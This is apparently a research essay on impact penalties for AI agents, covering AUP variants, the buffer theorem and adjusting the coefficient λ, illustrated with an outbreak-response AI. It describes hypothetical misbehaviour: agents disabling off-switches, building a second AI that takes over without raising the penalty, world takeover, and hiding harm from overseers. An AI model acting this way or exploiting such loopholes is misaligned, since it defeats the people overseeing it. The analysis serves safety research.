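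Naiff and Goel argue that an impact measure should overstate impact rather than understate it, because overstating only makes the AI do less than it could. They also suggest that the measure could treat an action as high-impact if anyone thinks it is. Both ideas make sense when doing less is acceptable. If the measure overstates every plan's impact by the same factor, both bounds fall by that factor and the ratio between them is unchanged. But some people will regard closing a border as an enormous change, while nearly everyone agrees that a takeover is one. Using the highest estimate might raise containment's impact from 10 to 25 and leave the takeover's at 100, which reduces the ratio from 18 to 6.

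The designer may not notice that she has left the usable range. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI might foresee long-term effects of its actions that people don't, so a plan that looks safe to her may not be. This problem is probably worse for large tasks, because their effects reach further and last longer. If so, her estimates become less reliable as the range narrows. For example, if k rises from 2 to 3 as containment's impact rises from 10 to 25, the ratio she needs rises from 4 to 9 while the actual ratio falls to 6. She can then be sure of choosing a safe λ for the smaller task but not for the larger one, even though a usable range still exists.

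If many organisations have powerful AIs, each has to keep its impact penalty strong enough. Turner lists this in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, among concerns he either shared or thought an intelligent critic might reasonably raise. In his scenario, people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, and they use low-impact agents while they look for a way to a stable future. The first person to make an agent too aggressive, or to drop the impact measure, "ends the game". If 50 organisations each had an independent 2% chance of setting λ too low, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 64%.

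Turner also lists competitive pressure as a reason to cut corners on safety, especially where a safety measure adds computing costs or training time. If an organisation's AI does nothing while its rivals' AIs may be doing useful work, the organisation has a reason to keep lowering λ. A wider usable range would make an accidental error less likely, but it wouldn't stop an organisation from switching the penalty off.

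## Can a different measure of impact widen the range?

A usable range exists only if containment yields more utility per unit of impact than the takeover does. Each plan's impact depends on what the designer measures. In the severe outbreak, where the AI had to close borders and redirect medical supplies, containment had an impact of 70 and the takeover had 100, so no λ made the AI choose containment. Suppose another measure gave the same two plans impacts of 7 and 100. The usable range would then run from about 0.0054 to 0.14, a factor of 27.

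Measures of change in the world probably can't separate the two plans this well. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the AI for shifting their probabilities. Taking over the world would almost certainly disturb some of these facts, but so would ending an epidemic. *Low impact* reports that other researchers "mostly shot down" Armstrong's early suggestions, but counts them as progress.

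### Measuring power instead of change

AUP instead measures changes in what the agent could achieve. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced it, uses the effect of making one paperclip as the unit of impact, and the designer sets a budget of N units. Utility can't exceed 1, and an action that uses the whole budget has a penalty of 1, so the agent never takes an action with an impact above N units. To set the budget, the health ministry would have to work out how many of these units an outbreak response would use.

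AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, so it also counts the vaccines and staff time that containment uses up. Turner later argued that the penalty could ignore losses and cover only gains in power. He conjectured that AIs with bad goals tend to cause catastrophes because power helps them achieve those goals. If that is right, an AI with no incentive to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal. In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner asks whether, before fully solving alignment, people could build AIs that don't seek power on their own.

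### Five versions of the penalty

In 2020, Turner worked through a series of formulas for penalizing power, each meant to fix a problem with the one before.

He started from ordinary AUP with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. An agent that collects resources, avoids shutdown or takes over the world becomes better able to survive, so this goal is a good stand-in for power. But a clever agent could build a machine that watches it and cuts its chances of survival back to their old level whenever it tries to survive. The agent could then gain any amount of power for its real task without a penalty.

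The second version closes this loophole by using the task itself as the auxiliary goal, so the measure registers any improvement in the agent's ability to do its task. However, this version also penalizes the reward the agent earns on the current step, which isn't power. The third version therefore compares only the agent's prospects from the next step onwards.

The fourth version changes the scale. The earlier ones divide by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing for a step, so the penalty for a given gain gets smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. The fourth divides by how much a step of inaction would cost the agent. The fifth ignores losses, so the agent can use up an opportunity or choose a less effective plan without a penalty. Its formula is

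PENALTY = max(V_a − V_∅, 0) / (V − Q(s, ∅))

V is the most discounted task reward the agent can expect from its current state. V_a and V_∅ are the same quantity one step later, after the agent has taken action a or done nothing, respectively. Q(s, ∅) is the task Q-value of doing nothing now.

These revisions greatly change the size of λ. In this example, an agent takes eight steps towards a goal and reaches it on the ninth, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Doing nothing leaves the agent where it is, and γ is 0.996. The last column gives the highest λ, calculated from the formulas, at which walking to the goal still beats doing nothing.

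| Version | Ability measured | Changes counted | Divided by | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying switched on | Gains and losses | Ability after inaction | About 1 |
| 2 | Doing the task | Gains and losses | Ability after inaction | 27 |
| 3 | Doing the task from the next step on | Gains and losses | Ability after inaction | 0.96 |
| 4 | Doing the task from the next step on | Gains and losses | Cost of inaction | 0.004 |
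| 5 | Doing the task from the next step on | Gains only | Cost of inaction | 0.12 |

The fourth version allows only a tiny λ because reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses all its future reward. The formula divides this loss by the very small loss from waiting one step, which gives a penalty of about 250λ. The fifth version removes that penalty, but each of the eight earlier steps still adds a penalty of about λ, because the agent gains about as much by taking a step towards the goal as it loses by waiting one step.

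Turner tried the fifth version on Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas the earlier one-step agent disabled it at any λ up to 1. In the table, an agent stops walking to a goal nine steps away at almost exactly 0.125. This estimate suggests that the agent accepts shutdown because it has become idle, as the one-step agent did above 1, so the lower threshold may not be much of an improvement. The threshold also falls as the task gets longer, to about 0.01 with 80 penalized steps instead of eight.

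Victoria Krakovna, who led the relative reachability study, expected this kind of result. She argued that a penalty based on the agent's own reward conflicts with the task, so the agent either does nothing or maximizes its reward, depending on λ. She wanted a test with three possible outcomes: putting a strawberry on a plate, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. To pass, the agent would have to choose the first at some λ, rather than only switching between the other two.

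The fifth version also limits the penalty for a single step to about λ, however much power the step brings. A takeover that needs 20 steps would therefore have a total impact of at most about 20. If containment took 500 steps and each scored 0.05, its impact would be 25. The takeover would then score lower than containment, and no value of λ could correct that.

### Gaining power through a second AI

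Under all these revisions, the agent could still build a second AI that pursues the same task and restrains the first agent. The penalty covers only the first agent's power, so the second could take over the world without increasing the penalty. Turner credits Ofer with first pointing out this loophole, and Armstrong described it in detail.

Building the second AI should incur a penalty, because it helps with the task, but the agent could avoid that penalty. Suppose the agent programs the second AI to spend its first turn restraining the agent if it is finished on time, and to start the task immediately if it is finished a turn late. The second AI then starts the task at the same time whether or not the agent pauses for a turn. Building and pausing leave the agent with the same prospects, so V_a equals V_∅ and the penalty is zero.

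In the outbreak example, this could reduce the takeover's measured impact from 100 to almost nothing. The takeover would then have a higher utility and a lower impact than containment, so the AI would choose it at every λ. Turner basically agreed with the objection and later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution. Armstrong hoped AUP could work for superintelligent AIs but expected it wouldn't, partly because he had seen so many impact measures fail.

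### When the task itself requires power

Even with a perfect measure of power, the ministry may have only a narrow range of penalty strengths to choose from, because containing an outbreak may take a lot of power. If the AI only analyses test results and advises officials, its gain in power might be 7 units. If it also directs laboratories, allocates vaccines and decides who may travel, the gain might be 40, which would reduce the ratio between the bounds from 27 to 3. The range closes at an impact of about 67, as it did when impact meant change in the world. Measuring power therefore helps most when the AI supplies knowledge to people who keep the authority to act.

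Turner accepts this limit. He expects AUP would probably stop an AI from making the future stable and safe on its own, because the AI would need power to do so and the penalty restrains good agents as much as bad ones. He thinks agents under the penalty could still do more limited work, such as construction or perhaps answering questions.

It is also hard to say which gains in ability are part of the task. Turner compares the idea to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without expanding production capacity. Rohin Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, buy a second factory or make the staff work longer hours. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it. An outbreak response raises the same question, because building new testing laboratories is part of the job and also makes the AI better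 able to do it.

Ignoring losses of power does widen the range when the AI needs extra authority only temporarily. Suppose containment requires 20 units of authority, all of which the AI hands back afterwards. Containment then has an impact of 40 if the measure counts changes in both directions, but 20 if it counts only gains. In a takeover the AI hands nothing back, so the impact is 100 either way. The ratio between the bounds rises from 3 to 8.

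But the ministry would lose protection against harm that brings the AI no power. Krakovna described an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The resulting pandemic might kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. A penalty on the AI's power would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic. She also pointed out that a penalty on gains in the agent's own reward can't prevent ordinary side effects. Turner agreed that such a penalty would do badly in SafeLife, but he was mainly worried about superintelligent AIs, which he thinks may cause large impacts mainly by gaining power.

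The virus example suggests measuring people's power instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI whose objective is to increase that power, measured over a wide variety of goals people might have, without pushing it to the maximum. Such an objective could favour containment, which keeps people alive and able to act, over a takeover that leaves them with no say. According to the paper, objectives of this kind might be safer than giving an AI a direct goal. The objective would replace the task score instead of correcting it with a penalty, so the ministry would have to trust the measure of human power.

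### Large effects from low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein still penalize change in the world but exempt the intended change. They argue that people can't list every harm in advance but have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want and can exempt it.

One way to widen the range is to compare only worlds in which the task succeeds. In one example, an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its owners later announce whether that stock outperformed the rest. If the AI had never started, a random system would have picked the stock, and the owners would still have announced a success one time in a thousand. The impact measure compares a world where the AI picked the winner with one where the random system did. The AI can therefore raise the chance of success without a penalty, but it is penalized for anything else it changes.

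The ministry could do the same by announcing the end of the outbreak once new cases stop. The measure would compare an outbreak that the AI contained with one that ended without the AI. The same people would survive in both cases, so saving them would add nothing to the penalty. This removes the basic difficulty with an inaction baseline in which the epidemic happens, which is that saving people adds to the penalty.

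This is safe only if success without the AI isn't too unlikely. If one outbreak in ten ends quickly through ordinary public health work, the baseline for comparison is an ordinary good outcome. But if only a military government that seized every laboratory could have ended the outbreak, the baseline already resembles a takeover. The method is therefore weakest when people most need the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that telling the AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, since it could do that without ending the outbreak.

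Their plan for the asteroid doesn't need a lucky success. Aiming the laser requires an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. The designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob, and give each a small chance of failing to start. Alice's objective covers only the case where Bob fails to start. It rewards her for outputting the correct x-coordinate and otherwise having a low impact. The laser would miss without Bob's y-coordinate, so her output would change almost nothing in that case. Bob's objective is the same, but for the y-coordinate and the case where Alice fails to start. Both AIs almost certainly start, and the laser hits the asteroid.

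Suppose the correct coordinate is worth 1 to Alice and has an impact of 0.1 in the world where Bob is off, while escaping and taking over is worth 1.5 and has an impact of 100. The usable range of penalty strengths for Alice then spans a factor of about 2,000. Her calculation doesn't include the enormous impact of deflecting the asteroid.

The designer has to divide the task so that neither half does much alone. This is easy when the halves are two coordinates, but half a vaccination campaign still saves lives, so each AI would count a large impact even if it believed the other was off. The method might suit one part of the response, such as a vaccine formula that is useless unless both halves are right.

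Alice must also never find out that Bob is running. Armstrong and Levinstein say that two robots that could see each other would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and their behaviour would probably become undefined. An AI that tracks an outbreak daily would soon notice that someone else was also fighting the outbreak. Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting each AI form a general concept of low impact for the case where the other is off, then apply that concept everywhere. But "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also counts as low impact when the other AI is off, and they found no easy way to rule out concepts like this.

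The designer also has to define what makes a coordinate correct. In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, observed that with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, people could use a safe AI that only solves mathematical problems. Without such a model, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and the coordinate it judges correct might affect the world in unintended ways.

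### Penalties that rise faster than impact

The designer can also keep the same impact measure and change how the penalty grows with impact. In the severe outbreak, containment has a utility of 1 and an impact of 70, and the takeover has a utility of 1.5 and an impact of 100. If the score is u − λ × i², containment beats inaction when λ is below 1/4,900 (about 0.0002) and beats the takeover when λ is above 0.5/5,100 (about 0.0001).

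| λ for squared impact | Do nothing | Contain | Take over | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0 | −0.23 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 0.00015 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | Contain |
| 0.00005 | 0 | 0.76 | 1 | Take over |

A squared penalty can select a plan that no linear penalty can. On the board with pins and a string, squaring the impacts moves the takeover's pin much further right than containment's. Without containment's pin, the string would cross containment's position at a height of 0.74. The pin is at a height of 1, so it pushes the string up.

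Steeper penalties widen the range of λ further. The upper bound is 2.1 times the lower one when the AI's score uses the square of the impact, 3.8 times with the cube and about 69 times with the tenth power. A tenth-power penalty is close to a hard impact limit, since it is negligible up to some level and overwhelming not far above it.

Much of this extra range disappears if the designer is unsure about the impacts rather than about λ. If the measure overstates every impact by a factor of 1.5, a squared penalty becomes 2.25 times too strong and a tenth-power penalty about 58 times too strong. With the squared penalty, the highest estimate of the overall scale of impact that still works is only 1.44 times the lowest. That ratio is only 1.53 with the tenth power, and 1.43 with a hard limit.

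A squared penalty also does little to discourage small side effects. At a λ of 0.00015, the first 10 units of impact add only 0.015 to the penalty, while going from 70 to 80 adds 0.225. The designer also has to square the total impact of a plan. If she squared each step's impact and added up the results, an AI that took over in 100 steps of 1 unit each would have a penalty of just 0.015. A linear penalty is the same however the AI divides up its plan.

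In the 2021 workshop paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested a squared penalty and three other non-linear scoring rules in four gridworlds. They applied the rules to the agent's estimates of its total future reward, which avoids the problem with small steps. They also multiplied either the task reward or the safety penalty by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 to see how much each rule depended on scale.

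Results with the squared penalty still depended on its coefficient. In a crate-pushing task, the average score during training was about −15 at the original scale and about 11 when the safety penalty was ten times larger before squaring. With another rule, which grows exponentially for losses and logarithmically for gains, the average score stayed between 10.5 and 11.1 at every task-reward scale the researchers tried, but fell to about −14 when they made the safety penalty ten times smaller.

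Smith and colleagues found no clear best performer across the four gridworlds, though the exponential and logarithmic rule did well most often. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well and differed mainly in how many mistakes they made while learning. The baseline was a method that uses a fixed safety threshold, not a linear penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether non-linear penalties find plans that linear ones miss, as they can in the outbreak calculation.

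Smith and colleagues also suggest that the AI could ask a person for guidance when the non-linear penalty rejects a plan that a linear one would accept and the AI has no other usable plan. During an outbreak, the ministry would then hear about a drastic plan before the AI carried it out or gave up on the task.

If seizing the phone network has both higher utility and lower impact than containment, no penalty that rises with impact, however steep, can make the AI choose containment. Only an impact measure that ranks the two plans differently can do that.

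## Can the coefficient be found by starting cautious and relaxing it?

A designer who trusts her impact measure still has to choose λ, and she can calculate the usable range only if she knows the utilities and impacts of plans that nobody has carried out. Relaxation avoids this calculation. She starts with λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowers it a little at a time, checking what the AI does after each change, until it does the task well enough.

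If a usable range exists, then as λ falls, the AI switches to the adequate plan before the overreaching one. Stopping at the first adequate result therefore leaves λ near the top of the range. In the original outbreak example, where the range runs from 0.0056 to 0.1, a ministry that halved λ at every step would stop between 0.05 and 0.1, at least nine times the value at which the AI would take over.

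Turner and colleagues suggest this procedure in *Conservative Agency*, after noticing that the gridworld agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner only at small values of λ. They write that one can "seemingly decrease λ until effective behavior is achieved", which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. By the earlier estimate for that gridworld, a designer who started at λ = 2 and kept halving it would find a well-behaved agent at 0.5.

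The word "seemingly" is justified because the procedure fails in their off-switch gridworld. A designer lowering λ there would see only idle agents until λ reached about 1. The one-step agent would then disable its off-switch and walk to the goal.

An agent may also be idle because it never learned the task, which is why Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training in SafeLife. A designer can still lower λ from one trial to the next, but train a new agent for each trial and raise λ from near zero to that trial's value. If she starts every agent at the full value, she may mistake a failure to learn for an excessive λ and keep lowering λ past the usable range.

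### How big the steps should be

Armstrong and Levinstein don't think the procedure is especially safe, because nobody knows how fast to lower the coefficient. A designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then skip past the safe values on the next step.

This can easily happen if she subtracts the same amount each time. Suppose she starts the outbreak AI with λ at 200,000 and lowers λ by 0.2 each step. After 999,999 steps, λ is 0.2 and the AI is still idle, and the next step takes λ to 0 and the AI takes over. If she halves λ each time instead, λ reaches about 0.095 on the 21st step, and the AI contains the outbreak. Halving can't skip a range whose upper bound is more than twice its lower bound.

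She also needs a safe place to start, which depends on the units of impact. In a puzzle from TurnTrout, a team has proved that there is a wide gap between the reasonable plans and the catastrophic ones, and it intends to start at R = 1 (which is also λ = 1) and relax the penalty from there. This could still be unsafe, because the proof concerns a ratio and doesn't show where the catastrophes begin. If the outbreak AI measured impact in units 1,000 times larger, containment would have an impact of 0.01 and the takeover 0.1. At λ = 1, containment would score 0.99 and the takeover 1.4, so the AI would take over on the first trial.

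TurnTrout proposes starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. The idea comes from the paperclip budget in Turner's 2018 version of AUP, which gives the AI a device that makes one paperclip on request. At every time step, the AI estimates the impact of using the device, and this estimate becomes the unit for measuring the impact of its plans. A bigger unit would make every plan's impact look smaller, so the AI might try to enlarge it. To prevent this, the formula gives a penalty of 1.01, more than any plan can earn, to any action that the AI expects to enlarge the unit. Turner also suggests using the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar acts, in case making a paperclip has an unusually large effect.

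λ halves when the budget rises from one paperclip to two, but falls by only 1% when it rises from 100 to 101. The largest relative changes in λ therefore come at the start, when the budget is too small for much to go wrong, and later changes are small enough that they could land in even a narrow range of suitable values.

The drawback is that if containing an outbreak has the impact of a billion paperclips, the ministry needs about a billion of these steps. Doubling the budget each time would take about 30, but to know whether doubling is safe, the ministry has to know how wide the usable range is.

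Turner warned in 2018 that nobody would know which new plans a bigger budget allowed until they tried it, so designers should stop raising it as soon as the system is useful. He accepted the criticism that greedy designers could abuse the scheme, but still preferred it to a method without an adjustable budget, because people using that method wouldn't know beforehand how much impact the AI would have.

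### The buffer theorem

TurnTrout's 2020 post gives a way to guarantee a minimum width for the range without listing all the plans. It defines an α-buffer, where α (alpha) is a positive number. In terms of λ, plans are α-buffered if the value by which the AI is sure to have abandoned inadequate plans is at least 1 + α times the value at which it might first choose a catastrophic one. With α = 1, the first value is at least twice the second, so a designer who halves λ at each step won't miss the range.

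The theorem uses four numbers, with utility running from 0 to 1. The impacts in this example are chosen to match the outbreak, and the rest follows an example in the post.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest impact of any undominated adequate plan | 10 |
| Lowest impact of any catastrophic plan | 100 |
| Utility of the best adequate plan | 0.7 |
| Utility of the worst adequate plan | 0.4 |

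Inadequate plans have a utility below 0.4. The best adequate plan has at least 0.3 more utility than any of them and at most 10 more units of impact. By the domination criterion, the AI therefore prefers the best adequate plan at any λ below 0.3/10, or 0.03.

A catastrophic plan has a utility of at most 1 and an impact of at least 100, so it can't beat doing nothing unless λ is below 0.01. The first threshold is three times the second, which gives a buffer of 2. In general, this simple version of the theorem guarantees an α-buffer when

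(lowest catastrophic impact / highest adequate impact) × (best adequate utility − worst adequate utility) ≥ 1 + α

Here the left-hand side is 10 × 0.3, or 3.

A refined version compares the catastrophe with the worst adequate plan instead of with doing nothing. That plan provides 0.4 of utility for at most 10 units of impact, so the catastrophe can add at most 0.6 of utility and adds at least 90 units of impact. The AI would choose the catastrophe only if λ were below 0.6/90, or about 0.0067. The upper threshold of 0.03 is 4.5 times this value.

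TurnTrout calls this result "4.5-buffering", but 4.5 is the ratio between the two thresholds. By the post's definition, that ratio equals 1 + α, so the buffer α is 3.5. One of the post's exercises confirms this. Its answer is that a buffer of 2.6 requires an impact ratio of at least 10 when the adequate plans have utilities from 0.5 to 0.7. With a ratio of 10, the refined formula gives 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6, which is 1 + 2.6. A designer who believed the buffer was 4.5 would think she could safely divide λ by 5.5, which would take it from 0.03 to about 0.0055, outside the guaranteed range.

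Even the refined version is cautious, because the best adequate plan is also available. Compared with that plan, a catastrophe adds at most 0.3 of utility and at least 90 units of impact, so the lower threshold is about 0.0033 and the ratio is 9.

The theorem doesn't require the designer to know how highly the AI would score a catastrophe, because utility can't exceed 1. It also covers half-measures she hasn't thought of, as long as they fall below her standard for an adequate plan. But it depends on the least impactful catastrophe, which may not be the one she worries about most.

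In the outbreak example, dividing every utility by 1.5 gives the takeover a utility of 1 and containment about 0.67. If the ministry accepts any plan that scores at least 0.5, the refined ratio is 9 × 0.167/0.5, or 3. If the ministry also counts seizing the phone network as a catastrophe, the lowest catastrophic impact drops from 100 to 40 and the ratio drops to 1, which leaves no buffer. The ratio also drops to 1 if the takeover is the only catastrophe but containment needs 25 units of impact instead of 10. A usable range still exists in both cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees one, so the ministry can't tell how large its steps may be.

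### Trials that change the world

The ministry can't reset an outbreak after each trial, as researchers can with a gridworld. At values of λ between about 0.057 and 0.2, the AI only closes the schools in the worst-hit town, so they are already shut when the ministry lowers λ again. If the closures have made people less willing to cooperate, the rest of the containment plan might add 15 units of impact instead of 7. The AI would then carry out the rest only at a λ below 0.027, rather than 0.057.

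The ministry could run the trials in a simulation, where it could let the simulated AI take over repeatedly and so find the lower bound as well as the upper one. Searching for the lower bound in the real world would risk an actual takeover.

Some omissions from a simulation do little harm because the search stops near the top of the range. If the simulation didn't include the phone network, the ministry would put the lower bound at 0.0056 instead of 0.013, but the λ it settled on, between 0.05 and 0.1, would still be safe. Underestimating the impact of containment is a bigger problem. If containment really has an impact of 25 units instead of 10, the true upper bound is 0.04, and the AI will do nothing when the ministry deploys it. So a simulated search probably errs towards inaction, unless the simulation misses an overreaching plan that offers a lot of utility for very little impact.

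An AI that plans ahead could also write down its chosen plan at each λ and wait for approval, so the ministry could reject as many plans as it wanted before any was carried out. But a proposal also affects the people who read it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting an AI's message from the impact penalty, and they warn that this confines the danger to the message but doesn't remove it. The approach also wouldn't work for a model-free agent like the one in the gridworlds, which has no plan to write down.

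### When there is time for only one attempt

Lowering λ in small steps takes time, and an emergency can get worse in the meantime. Suppose the ministry starts at a λ of 0.2 and needs a week to see what the AI does at each setting. As the outbreak spreads, the impact needed to contain it doubles every week. The utilities stay at 1 and 1.5, and the takeover's impact stays at 100.

| Week | Impact of containment | λ | Contain | Take over | The AI's choice |
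|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2 | −1 | −18.5 | Do nothing |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | −1 | −8.5 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 40 | 0.05 | −1 | −3.5 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 80 | 0.025 | −1 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 4 | 160 | 0.0125 | −1 | 0.25 | Take over |

The upper bound falls as fast as λ does, so λ never drops below it, and the range closes before week 3. Bigger steps would have been safer here. If the ministry had divided λ by five after the first week, the AI would have contained the outbreak in week 1 at a λ of 0.04. The range in that week spans a factor of eight, so dividing by five couldn't have skipped it, but the ministry would have needed to know the range's width beforehand.

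Some tasks allow only one attempt, such as firing the last available rocket at an asteroid, so the designer can't adjust λ after seeing what the AI does. TurnTrout claims that the four numbers in the theorem are enough to choose a λ that gives a reasonable, non-catastrophic plan on the first try. In the example above, any λ between 0.0067 and 0.03 would work, and choosing about 0.014 would leave a margin of roughly a factor of two on either side.

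This is the best available answer to the single-attempt problem, but she has to know the actual impact of an adequate plan in the units the AI uses, not just the impact ratio. If she believes the impact is 10 but it is actually 60, the AI does nothing at a λ of 0.014. If instead she has overlooked a harmful plan with a utility of 1 and an impact of 25, that plan scores 0.65 and the best adequate plan scores 0.56, so the AI chooses the harmful one. In ordinary work, she could correct the first mistake by lowering λ and trying again.

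Rehearsals on smaller tasks can make the estimate of impact more reliable. Suppose the ministry first uses the AI on local outbreaks and finds that the AI starts to act at a λ of about 1 when containment needs 1 unit of impact, 0.5 when it needs 2 and 0.25 when it needs 4. The ministry can then predict an upper bound on λ of about 0.1 for an outbreak that needs 10, provided that success is worth the same to the AI each time.

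Rehearsals can't reveal the lower bound in the same way. An AI handling a village outbreak gains very little by seizing the national phone network, so its restraint there is weak evidence that it would leave the network alone in a national emergency. The staff would also have to stop lowering λ at the first success, so they wouldn't learn how much further it could fall before the AI chose an overreaching plan.

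### Tasks that can't be done by halves

With an ordinary task, the designer gets some warning as she lowers λ. A cleaning robot might pick up one cup, then clear a table, then tidy the room, and she can stop if it starts throwing things away. Deflecting an asteroid has no such stages, so the AI stays idle until λ falls to the upper bound and then carries out a very large plan.

Naiff and Goel note that relaxing the coefficient assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from safe and ineffective to harmful and effective. This assumption fails when a task is indivisible, although that doesn't always make the range narrower.

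The lack of half-measures can even help, by the buffer theorem. If every plan for the asteroid either fails completely or has a utility of at least 0.9, no inadequate plan has a utility above 0, so the designer can treat the gap between adequate and inadequate plans as 0.9. With a tenfold impact ratio, the refined formula gives a threshold ratio of about 8, compared with 4.5 in the earlier example.

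She loses the chance to learn from small results, so she has to choose her step size in advance and trust the theorem's four numbers. A simulation can provide some of the warning those results would have given, especially for an asteroid, whose motion is much easier to predict than a population's response to an epidemic. Rehearsals help less, because nudging a small rock tests the laser and perhaps the impact measure, but doesn't show what else the AI might do when a planet's survival depends on its success.

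The theorem also can't help when a large task has no usable range of λ, as in the severe outbreak. With smaller steps, the ministry would only learn more precisely the λ at which the AI goes from doing nothing to taking over.

### Recognising an adequate result in time

The designer has to know when to stop lowering λ. Suppose the AI starts an adequate containment plan at a λ of 0.08, but cases take four weeks to start falling. The ministry sees no improvement and halves λ every week. After three weeks, before the plan has had time to work, λ is 0.01. The AI then abandons containment and seizes the phone network, because that now scores 1.0 against 0.9 for containment.

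A rule about waiting would prevent this mistake but add more delay. A simulation could also identify early signs of success, such as how many contacts the AI traces in the first few days. If the disaster hasn't begun, though, waiting may not help, because an AI that prevents an outbreak produces the same visible result as an idle AI in a year without one. The ministry would then have to judge the plan directly, before anyone could see whether it was needed.

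Delayed harm is even harder to recognise, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that its overseers don't. Naiff and Goel connect this with the research problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Without a solution, the ministry could judge a plan adequate even though the AI's own predictions showed that it wasn't. Rehearsals would give false reassurance about any harm that appeared only after they ended.

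The penalty may even make some harm harder to see, which is a problem because a designer who relaxes λ until she sees a good result also relies on seeing bad ones. Turner expected in 2018 that an AUP agent would take great care not to change its chances of being switched off. This gives it a reason to avoid doing anything people would dislike, but he added that it would cause small harms only if it was practically sure nobody would discover them.

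### If catastrophes are closer than they look

The buffer theorem assumes that the impact measure assigns catastrophes much more impact than adequate plans, and it specifies how much more is needed. If adequate plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, guaranteeing a buffer of 1 requires every catastrophic plan to have at least five times the impact of the adequate plans. TurnTrout concedes that any argument for such a ratio will be informal, but thinks it would at least be "informal reasoning about the right thing", which is better than a feeling that the penalty is probably severe enough.

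If the assumption is false, starting cautiously gives no protection. Suppose the AI finds a loophole like the second AI described earlier, and the takeover's measured impact drops to 0.01. The takeover then beats doing nothing at any λ below 150, while containment does so only below 0.1. Even if the ministry started λ at a million, the AI's first action would still be to take over, no matter how slowly the ministry lowered it.

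A conservative first setting can't fix this, because the designer calculates it from the same mistaken impacts. Small rehearsals may not reveal the loophole, since an AI that only has access to a village clinic's computer probably can't build a second AI. A simulation is more useful, because the designer can correct the impact measure if the simulated AI exploits the loophole. But the simulation has to allow plans like building a second AI, and a more capable AI may later find a loophole that the simulated one missed.

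## Can the coefficient adjust itself from observed harm?

When a ministry relaxes λ by hand, someone has to judge every trial and decide when to stop. Overman and Bayati replace that person with a rule that raises λ whenever the AI causes harm and lowers it slightly whenever it doesn't. The designer chooses how often the AI may cause harm and doesn't have to calculate a usable range for λ.

Their method brings an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents. At each step, the main model proposes several actions and gives each one a utility score, U. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models, also score every action. The penalty, Δ (delta), adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for the default, so the overseers replace AUP's auxiliary goals. The agent takes the action with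 the highest value of

U − λ × Δ

After each action, the rule needs a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. It then changes λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η (eta) sets the step size. If α is 0.01 and η is 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.099, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.001. The rises and falls cancel out when one action in 100 is harmful, which is the target rate. The formula has no SCALE term because the rule adjusts λ to whatever units the overseers use.

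### The guarantee and its conditions

Let λ̄ (lambda-bar) be the value of λ at which the agent takes the default in every situation, and let λ₀ be the starting value. Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

The total change in λ is η times the difference between the total loss and α times the number of steps. So if the average loss stayed above α for long, λ would have to rise a long way. But λ can't rise above λ̄ + η, because once it reaches λ̄ the agent takes the default, causes no harm, and λ falls again. The extra term in the bound comes from the largest rise λ could make, and it shrinks as the number of steps grows. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose.

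The rule and most of this proof come from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). Overman and Bayati show that an AUP-style penalty meets the conditions. The sets of situations and actions must be finite, and every action other than the default must have some penalty. The rule must also receive the correct loss after every action, and λ₀ can't be more than η above λ̄. The most demanding condition is that the default never causes any loss.

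Doing nothing in an outbreak is harmful. If the ministry counts preventable deaths as a loss, the rule raises λ when it should lower it. An AI that is idle at a λ of 0.2 has a loss near 1 at every step, so λ keeps rising and the AI never acts. The ministry could instead count only the harm that the AI's own actions cause. The guarantee would then hold, but it wouldn't cover preventable deaths that occur while the AI does nothing.

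Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe option may not exist, and that finding one requires knowledge of the field. For an outbreak, the best candidate might be the response that health workers would run without the AI.

The need for a correct loss after every action is easier to relax. If reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the extra term grows by only D/(t + 1), which is about 0.03 after 1,000 days with one step a day and a four-week delay. Random errors in the reports also tend to average out, but systematic errors, such as those caused by an AI hiding the harm it does, don't. If half of all harmful actions go unreported, the AI could cause harm at twice the target rate indefinitely.

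### Results in two games and a gridworld

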